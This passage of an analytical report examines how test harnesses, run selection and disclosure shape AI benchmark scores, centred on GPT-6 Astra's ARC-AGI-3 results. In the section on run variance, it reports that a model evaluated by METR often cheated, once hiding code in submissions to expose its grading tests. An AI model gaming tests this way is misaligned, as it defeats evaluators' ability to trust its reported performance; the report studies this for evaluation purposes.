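ARC Prize reports that Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. The token figure covers 167 "game-reasoning pairs" (one game at one level of reasoning effort) that Astra solved under both harnesses. The pairs include both public and semi-private games. If ARC Prize ran all 80 of those games at all six levels, the 167 pairs are about a third of the 480 it ran. ARC Prize doesn't make clear whether the speed figure covers only the same pairs.

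Comparing only the games that Astra solved both ways is sensible, because a run that ends early without a solution uses few tokens but isn't efficient. However, this leaves out the games where the harness mattered most, which Astra solved only with the adapter. The 49% also can't be compared directly with Sol's sixfold reduction, because ARC Prize counted all of Astra's tokens, including input, while OpenAI counted only Sol's output tokens.

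Astra's published scores vary. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at "max", and that the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, has 99.95%. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a social media post. ARC Prize's table is the best source for both harnesses because it shows which settings produced each score.

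### How much better is Astra than Sol?

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later acknowledged that its coverage had done so without mentioning the harness. Sol's score came from July's official harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is its 62.7% under the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score from two months earlier.

The harness doesn't add a fixed number of points to every model, so the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% can't simply be divided into 55 for the better model and 37 for the better harness. On the public games, retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to Sol's score. On the semi-private games, the Provider Adapter harness added between 36 and 81 points to Astra's, depending on reasoning effort. Dividing the improvement properly would also require Sol's semi-private score under the Provider Adapter harness,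 which ARC Prize hasn't published.

Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's experiment even with retained reasoning and compaction, so most of its shortfall had a cause other than memory. Astra scored well above that under the Standard harness without its earlier reasoning. The games differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Astra was much better at working out games or at taking notes, and probably at both.

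The Provider Adapter scores also show that Astra could work out nearly all of these games when it kept its reasoning. Its failures under the Standard harness are therefore weak evidence that the puzzles were too hard for it, and stronger evidence that it had trouble choosing and recording what it would need later. The argument over which harness is fair is partly about whether a test of general intelligence should include that skill.

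### Models released since Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that, according to results ARC Prize published on 4 December, it scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% under the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%.

| Model | Release (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
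|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't label the harness. It almost certainly belongs in the Provider Adapter column, because the list's scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, and Fable 5.2's Standard score is much lower than 97.7%.

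These results make it unlikely that the gap is specific to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained almost 48 points from its adapter, more than GPT-6 Astra did. Fable 5.2 gained only about 16. It may write better notes than the others, or Anthropic's context-management features may add less. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and each provider's adapter uses different features.

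The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness and about 2 points behind it with the adapters. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the leading models, while the Standard scores still span more than 30 points.

Smaller and cheaper models still score much lower. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, again without naming the harness. Tufa Labs' winning entry in the foundation's competition scored 72.56%, but it was tested on the fully private games and had to run offline, so it doesn't belong in the same ranking.

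## Which test setup gives the fair score?

ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores and treats both as valid. Under its March 2026 rules, only a score like the 62.7% could have gone on the official leaderboard, but by September ARC Prize was also reporting the 99.9%. Between those dates, ARC Prize, OpenAI and outside developers argued over how much help a model may have during a test of general intelligence.

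### ARC Prize's case for a minimal harness

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it announced that official scores would use no harness. It meant that every model would get the same short instruction, with no tools and no game-specific software. The wording was loose, since every model needs some harness to play.

The main reason given in *ARC-AGI-3* is that the foundation views general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that nobody designed or trained the system for, so an AGI shouldn't need an engineer to prepare it for each new task. ARC Prize compares its test to a person entering the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. If engineers write strategies into the harness, the score partly measures the engineers' work.

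People can tailor a harness to ARC-AGI-3 in two ways. Someone who has seen the public games can tune it to those games, or someone can fill it with advice that suits ARC-AGI-3 games in general but nothing else. Faisal describes how Reki, an entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, had hard-coded rules that steered exploratory clicks towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules are sensible for the games, but a person came up with them.

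The other reason is comparability. ARC Prize began verifying scores because companies and other outsiders had used different data and prompts, among other things, to produce theirs. The stated aim of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is to give every test-taker, human or AI, exactly the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy.

### What custom harnesses achieved

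ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made. Replaying moves takes no understanding of the games, so a perfect public score can come entirely from human work.

Before the launch, the foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University let the model search its record of the game with Python code. With this harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. It scored 0% on bp35 with and without the harness.

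ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls, so the test's format had not held it back. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its builders had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't.

The conclusion about unseen games is stronger than the evidence supports. According to the paper, tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game.

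The Duke team's agent also appears on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers submit their own results, with a score of 50.2% on the public set. If that figure comes from the same test, the agent averaged at least 43% on the 22 games its builders hadn't seen, even if it scored 100% on the other three. The harness evidently helped on some new games and not on others.

Other entries on the list range from 5.2% to 100%. All the scores below are for the 25 public games.

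| Harness | How it works | Listed (2026) | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General agent with memory and code execution | May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents with fixed roles build a shared model of the game in code | May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| Read-Grep-Bash Agent (Duke team) | Searches the game logs and analyses them in Python | March | 50.2% | Not given |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites a simulation of the game | July | 78.4% | $1,040 |
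| baseline1 | Writes and checks a program that models the game, then plans with it | July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | Must show that a theory fits the recorded history before spending moves on it | July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | Keeps one conversation per game and can request a tested simulation | July | 100% | $2,986 |

ARC Prize ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent for everyday computer tasks, after adapting it to play the games. It scored 5.2%, which suggests that memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score. But the list doesn't show which model OpenClaw used, and models improved quickly between May and July, so some of the difference between its score and Tycho's probably comes from the models.

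The chip maker Nvidia produced the best-known result. Its agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), began as a tool for speeding up low-level programs on graphics chips. It keeps a lasting record of what it has tried, and a supervising process redirects it when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of ARC-AGI-3 and scored 100%. The Next Web described this as taking Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, and the subtitle of Nvidia's post makes much the same comparison.

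NVIDIA's 100% is for the public set only. The 30.2% is ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games, with a different reasoning setting and without AVO. Further down its post, NVIDIA warns readers not to treat the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. According to an editor's note, the company later reworded the post to separate the sets more clearly. ARC Prize doesn't put public scores on its official leaderboard, so there is no official baseline to compare with the 100%.

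AVO is also hard to classify. The agent was general and received no description of the rules or goals, but Nvidia based parts of the connection to the games on VISTA, a harness other developers had made for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize ran a similar test with Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code in a sealed workspace. On the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one for the moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. Astra came up with this strategy in a workspace the engineers supplied, so the complaint that a harness score measures the engineers' work is weaker here. ARC Prize still treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

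### Are hidden games enough protection?

Some developers think ARC Prize never needed a rule excluding harnesses. They argue that a harness over-fitted to the public games will already do badly on the hidden set, which contains games its builders have never seen.

The foundation's competition, which ranks entries on hidden games, offers some support. The developer of forge, which took third place in the first round, found that results on the public games predicted the leaderboard poorly. His best run had the extra machinery switched off. According to Faisal, the first-place team, Tufa Labs, reported that hand-crafted tools made its model worse.

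ARC Prize uses hidden games in the same way to verify outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 percentage points of each other, a check that a replay program would fail.

Hidden games offer less protection against advice that suits the whole benchmark, because they have the same grid, controls and level structure as the public ones. A rule about clicking on button-like shapes could raise scores on both sets, and the two results would agree. The higher score would still not show how the model would cope with a different kind of problem.

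A developer who tries hundreds of harnesses on the hidden games and reports the best one will get an inflated score, partly by luck. Each test of a commercial model also costs ARC Prize money and risks leaking the semi-private games. None of the ARC-AGI-3 results on the community leaderboard comes from the semi-private set, so we don't know how well those harnesses would do on it.

Some critics also suspect the foundation's motives. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called harnesses the obvious next step for problems like these and wondered whether ARC Prize had excluded them to keep its benchmark from becoming obsolete before release. The user argued that a human-made harness had already saturated ARC-AGI-3. If momom2 meant the replay program, that program had saturated only the public games, because it needs recorded solutions.

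### OpenAI's case for testing models as people use them

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official setup switched off retained reasoning and compaction, two ordinary features that its models have in training and in its own products. It argued that a score obtained without them measures a configuration it doesn't recommend to anyone. The complaint was not about custom harnesses.

OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled it because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire in other setups. These games are weak evidence about learning from scratch, since there are many guides to them online. The before-and-after test on ARC-AGI-3, in which the two features nearly tripled Sol's score, is much better evidence that a model can score below its ability in a generic harness. OpenAI added that it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on at least one other public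 benchmark to discarded reasoning.

ARC Prize reasonably replies that a test of adaptability should include conditions that a model's training didn't prepare it for, and that keeping useful notes is a skill a general intelligence ought to have. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, as ARC Prize points out, and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with this harness.

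But people in the testing centre could remember their plans and why they had made their last move. If the aim is to treat people and machines alike, letting a model keep its reasoning between moves brings the test closer to the human conditions. The match still isn't exact, because a model with its full history can reread old screens cell by cell, while a person has to rely on a blurry memory.

OpenAI's advice on comparing models is less convincing. It recommends running evaluations with its preferred settings, including its own API, because they best match how people use ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. That makes sense for comparing two OpenAI models. But in a comparison with Google's or Anthropic's models, each model would need its own provider's preferred settings and API, so the test conditions would differ.

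### Chollet's distinction

In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He accepted general API features, provided they were not developed for the benchmark and every API user could turn them on.

This rule is more workable than "no harness". It depends on where a feature came from and who can use it, so it can allow a model to keep its memory without allowing an engineer to explain the games. It also fits what ARC Prize wrote in March, when it expected the best general ideas from harness research to move behind the API over time. Step-by-step reasoning had already done this. It began as a way of prompting models from outside and later became part of the models that companies sell.

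The API boundary did not reliably separate a model from its harness. Under the March rules, ARC Prize gave models no tools but acknowledged that a model might be using its own behind the API, where nobody outside the company could see. A company could therefore have run a hidden code tool on its servers and still received a "no harness" score, while a documented memory setting remained off.

Chollet conceded that his rule creates "a potential parity issue", because providers offer different settings. If one company's compaction writes excellent summaries and another's loses important details, the first company's model could score higher even when the second's is better at working out games. Chollet considered this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

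The old approach may also have treated companies unequally. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older style of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the uniform setup put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Decoder read Chollet's reply as an admission that it had, but Chollet said only that ARC Prize and OpenAI had gone back and forth over how best to test OpenAI's models, especially with compaction.

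### Is the Provider Adapter proprietary?

Sources give conflicting descriptions of the harness behind the 99.9% score. The software developer Simon Willison called it OpenAI's "custom" harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) described it as specific to OpenAI. The Next Web also attributed it to OpenAI, but noted that it uses documented features that any developer can call.

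OpenAI's public documentation largely supports the view that OpenAI developed compaction for general use. *Compaction* shows developers how to switch the feature on with a single setting, using a long coding task as the example. The reference page *Compact conversation* uses GPT-6 Astra as its example model, and its sample response is dated December 2025, more than three months before ARC-AGI-3 launched. That date is consistent with development for general use, though a timestamp in an example doesn't prove a release date.

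The harness belongs to ARC Prize, which defines it in its testing policy and documents it in its open-source repository, and the memory features are OpenAI's. So the Provider Adapter seems to pass both of Chollet's tests, and calling it "custom" is misleading if that suggests somebody built the setup for these games.

"Proprietary" is accurate in another sense. Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* explains that OpenAI encrypts the saved reasoning and the compacted history. Developers can store both and send them back to OpenAI, but they can't read them or transfer them to another company's model. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' saved reasoning. Mozilla AI builds open-source AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to prefer open alternatives, but the technical point doesn't depend on that.

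Encryption limits how far anyone can check compliance with Chollet's rule. ARC Prize publishes replays of every move, but it can't read what a provider's system preserved between moves. In principle, a company could tune its summaries for grid games without anyone noticing. ARC Prize's main safeguard is a revenue requirement for its verified leaderboard. Companies that offer models through an API must earn over $10 million a month, on the theory that a business with many customers has to make its features work for all of them. This incentive is plausible, but it doesn't rule out such tuning.

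A developer who pays for Astra through OpenAI's API can use the same memory features as the system that scored 99.9%. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it concluded that an assembled system earned that score while OpenAI sells a model, because OpenAI also sells the system's parts. A developer who doesn't use those features and sends Astra only its visible notes should expect a score closer to the Standard result.

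### From "no harness" to two labelled scores

Under ARC Prize's March policy, the official leaderboard would show commercial models with no harness, and the community leaderboard would show what developers could achieve with a harness. ARC Prize considered harness research economically valuable, but warned against reading community scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. It still doesn't verify community scores except in extraordinary cases.

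In July, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's experiment by defending a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, though Chollet was calling such settings fair at the time. On 3 September, it published Astra's results under both harnesses and committed to reporting both in future. By November, its testing policy listed the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses as two evaluation conditions used to answer different questions, with results reported separately and clearly labelled.

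ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard by default, though it may select an exceptional open-source system for verification. It also leaves tools such as code execution off unless it states otherwise. It doesn't allow web search, because a search could leak the hidden tasks.

ARC Prize's policy caps spending on each semi-private run at $10,000, with no exceptions mentioned, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. In September, the ARC Prize leaderboard still had a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy in either place.

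The limit may be left over from the earlier puzzles, which were much cheaper to run. ARC Prize was more careful with an earlier expensive result. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet reported the two figures separately, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. Astra has no score within the limit under either harness.

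This matters little for the comparison between 62.7% and 99.9%, because both runs broke the limit and the higher-scoring run was cheaper. It matters more for outside developers. The systems they submit for verification can cost at most $10,000 to run and must finish within 12 hours, so nobody could have submitted one as expensive to run as Astra.

### Which score answers which question?

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions, and Astra's is 62.7%. Every model gets the same interface and has to manage its own notes. But a model that depends heavily on its earlier reasoning is hurt more by this setup than one that writes good notes, so the ranking reflects note-taking as well as the ability to work out games.

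The Provider Adapter score is the right measure of what a deployed system can do, and Astra's is 99.9%. It estimates how Astra would perform on unfamiliar games of this kind for a developer who follows OpenAI's advice. Adapter scores from different companies can also be compared, but only as scores for whole products, because a higher score may come from a better model, better memory software or both.

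It is harder to choose a score for ARC Prize's own question, whether a system learns new skills as efficiently as a person. The foundation believes an AGI should pass under the Standard harness. That is a reasonable extra demand, but the foundation's definition of AGI doesn't require it, and the people who set the human baseline never had to meet it. The adapter score is probably the better guide to the narrower question of how efficiently Astra learns these games compared with people.

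## Do other benchmarks depend on the setup, and what should a score report disclose?

Scores on other benchmarks also depend on the harness, as they do on ARC-AGI-3. SWE-bench Pro asks a system to fix problems in real software projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took both figures from the software vendor Morph's leaderboard. With SEAL, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other, so a 9.5-point gain would have moved the sixth-placed model into first.

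A company's own harness doesn't always get the best score from its model. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and its leaderboard includes Claude Opus 4.6 with many harnesses. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of these entries, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest score came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Different teams built and submitted these systems, and some may have tuned theirs to the benchmark, so the range partly reflects how hard each team tried.

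### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed experiment avoids this problem by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four models with four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks and attempted each task four times. They ran only three models on two of the benchmarks because the fourth couldn't process images. They analysed 52,168 attempts, including some extra runs outside the crossed design.

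One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench-45, consists of 45 software problems that would each take an experienced developer an estimated hour or more. The model MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% of them on average with the harness OpenCode, but only 30.6% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 32.2% with OpenCode and 36.1% with Codex CLI. MiniMax therefore solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek with OpenCode, but slightly fewer with Codex CLI.

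The paper doesn't report how much of the variation came from the models and how much from the harnesses. But it lists the average score for every combination, and for the four benchmarks with a full grid of 16 combinations, a standard analysis of variance on those averages gives this split:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Customer service | 86% | 3% | 11% |
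| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command line | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Long software fixes | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with a very long context | 9% | 67% | 23% |

"Pairing" is the remaining variation, which comes from some models suiting some harnesses better than others and from chance. Rows may not total exactly 100% because of rounding.

The harness made almost no difference to scores on VitaBench but accounted for most of the difference on LOCA-Bench, which may be because LOCA-Bench leaves more for the harness to do. On VitaBench, the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools, so every system acted through the same set of service functions. LOCA-Bench fills the context window with material the system has to keep track of, and MiniMax scored 12.7% on it with one harness and 87.0% with another. ARC-AGI-3 also involves long histories, and its two harnesses differ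 mainly in how they handle them, so a large effect there is not surprising. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment compared whole harnesses and didn't switch single features on and off.

A poor match between model and harness can also be hard to notice. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4% with OpenCode and 12.0% with Codex CLI. Every Codex CLI attempt ended normally, so a check for crashes would have found nothing wrong.

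*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a smaller experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, running every combination twice on 100 software tasks. The average variance in scores was 18.48 between harnesses and 2.37 between models, a ratio of about 7.8.

That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers picked models with similar positions on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They limit their claim to models of comparable ability and don't present the ratio as universal. They also count six of nine possible reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a lead of one solved attempt out of 200, which could easily be luck.

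### Do different harnesses rank the models the same way?

If a harness raised every model's score by the same amount, it would not change their ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the effect of a harness is across models. Their main data were 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, made by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks.

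They call their statistic inter-scaffold reliability. It works like a measure of agreement between two judges at a diving competition. If one judge is more generous to everybody, the order of the divers stays the same and the judges still agree. They disagree when one judge prefers divers whom the other marks down. In outline:

```
                                  shared variation
inter-scaffold reliability = -------------------------------------------
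                             shared variation + harness-specific variation
```

Differences between models count as shared variation if they appear with both harnesses. Harness-specific variation comes from chance and from models that do better with one harness than with the other. A value of 1 means the models rank the same with both harnesses, and a value of 0 means the ranking from one harness doesn't help predict the ranking from the other.

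The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, two harnesses would agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 55% of the time at 0.151 and about 82% of the time at 0.852, compared with 50% by chance.

Neither estimate is precise, because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses and none had more than three. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ, but by an uncertain amount.

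Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable. They scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on the same scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to which system did better but a poor one to which model is better.

Adding tasks doesn't fix this. With infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, and it wouldn't rise by more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would help much more, raising reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

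ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness but lower with the provider adapters. More games would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't show which model is better.

### When the harness does the hard steps

A harness can also hide real differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, as reported in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The system being tested has to download pages of trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and subtotals, and submit a clean list.

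On the original leaderboard, the models Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which were the steps the benchmark was supposed to test.

The scoring was faulty too. It checked the format of a submission and the system's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A list of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct list.

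The researchers then tried all four combinations of harness and scoring with seven models, on one task with five runs per combination:

| | Original scoring | Checked against the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness does the hard steps | All seven models: 0.987 | All seven models: 1.000 |
| Model does the hard steps | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Fixing the scoring alone did not separate the models, because the harness submitted the same list whichever model it used. Having the models do the work did separate them, but the original scoring still misgraded some, giving GPT-5 0.768 for perfect lists and Llama 3.3 70B 0.523 for entirely wrong ones. The scores accurately reflected each model's work only when both changes were made.

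The lowest scores still need careful interpretation. In an intermediate setup, where the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When Llama had to do everything itself, it submitted an empty list. Its score of zero therefore partly reflects trouble with a clerical task rather than bad decisions about failed downloads.

Zhang and colleagues draw the general rule that a score measures a model's ability only if the model makes all the decisions the benchmark claims to test. ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well by this rule even with the Provider Adapter harness, although the adapter partly takes over deciding what to remember. Astra still had to work out each game and choose every move, and its score came from its progress in the game, not from its own account of that progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly with the same two memory features, so these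 features don't make every model look strong.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On ComtradeBench, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 over 50 runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. Although the averages are close, someone who needed consistent results would have good reason to prefer Haiku.

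Because scores vary between runs, a company can also raise its score by choosing which run to publish. Suppose a company runs its model five times and gets 57%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 63%. The average is 60%, but the company publishes 63%. A customer who runs the test once should expect about 60%. A rival whose model averages 61% might run it once, publish 61%, and appear to be behind. The more runs the company makes, the higher its best score will tend to be, even though the model hasn't changed.

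Choosing the best attempt at each task, instead of the best complete run, inflates the score far more. A model with an even chance of solving each task averages 50%, but given four attempts, it solves about 94% of the tasks at least once. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax with OpenCode averaged 62.8% on SWE-bench-45 but would have scored 82.2% if only its best attempt at each task had counted. The average estimates how often a single attempt will succeed. The higher score is also useful to a programmer who can make several attempts and reliably check which one works.

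Testers also have to decide which runs count. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
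|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and data. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model solves problems as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do if it stopped cheating. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR adds that the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

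### How OpenAI's launch figures changed

OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed several times in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. It first told Fortune that the cause was a software bug, then an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

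| Measure | Model | First copy | About 5:20 p.m. | When Fortune reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

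ExploitBench tests hacking. OpenAI was considering a return to 5.5% on this benchmark because Sol had reached 11.5% at a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate for each available model. That variation could explain many of the changes, but it's a poor explanation for Fable 5.1's drop of nearly 10 points on FrontierMath. According to Forlini, scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so a switch to a different source or test condition seems more likely than random variation. OpenAI didn't say which of these caused the drop.

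Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who also worked on *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, were more suspicious. Fortune raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. Reuel and Hardy said that companies can do this very quickly and that it helps their marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document that is supposed to explain the tests. The card didn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

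Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, found the changes less surprising. A score depends on the model version, the time and computing allowed, the harness and the grading, all of which are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. When another AI model does the grading, the grades can vary even if nothing else changes.

The evidence doesn't show which account is right. The Next Web concluded that the changes mostly favoured Astra, and Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score did end up almost 5 points lower than in the first copy. But OpenAI reversed the most flattering change, the halved hallucination rate. It also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller. Deliberate inflation would probably have favoured Astra more consistently.

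The complaint about disclosure is stronger, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. According to a note in the post, each score is the maximum at any reasoning effort, but the note doesn't give the number of results OpenAI chose from. Chen proposed that a company revising a score should say what changed in the test. That would have let readers tell a correction from a more favourable rerun.

### What should a score report state?

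Researchers have made several proposals for a standard record of the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" that includes the tools, context handling, retry rules and any checks on the model's output. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, computing environment and test data, along with at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

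In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight parts, including memory, tools and permissions. They also propose recording changes during a run, because some coding systems can now rewrite their own tools and settings, so a description from the start may no longer be accurate by the end. One of their examples shows why a report should give the number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile with one harness and 12% with another. That is a sixfold difference, but with 50 tasks it means one solved task against six.

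The model version matters as much as the harness. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, got a score closer to 10% in April 2025. Both scores were reported as o3 on FrontierMath, but according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, the first came from a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had changed in the meantime.

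Two scores can be compared only if each report includes at least the nine items below. The right-hand column lists these items for Astra's best-known result on ARC-AGI-3.

| Item | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, as tested for its launch on 3 September 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Harness and version | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 |
| Tools | None: no code execution or web search |
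| Memory handling | Retained reasoning and compaction, both run by OpenAI |
| Test set | The 55 semi-private games, scored against the median-player baseline |
| Number of runs | One at this setting |
| Cost | $18,817 |
| Selection rule | The highest of six runs, one at each level of reasoning effort |

A stricter record would give exact version numbers for the model and the harness code instead of dates, and the conversation length at which compaction starts. The table is still far more informative than the opening of OpenAI's launch post, which gives the 99.9% without any of these conditions.

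The headline score of 99.9% is slightly inflated because it is the highest of six Provider Adapter runs. Those runs averaged 98.3%, and there was no obvious reason to pick the "high" setting over "max" before seeing the results, so a developer planning a single run should expect a score closer to 98%. The 62.7% score is also the highest of six runs, but selection probably inflated it less because it comes from the "max" setting, which most people would have chosen in advance.

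The record for the 62.7% score would need four changed entries: "max" for reasoning effort, Standard for the harness, the model's own notes for memory handling, and $26,098 for cost. A similar record for Sol's 7.8% would have shown readers at once that it wasn't comparable with the 99.9%.

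## Can preparation for a test produce a high score without general ability?

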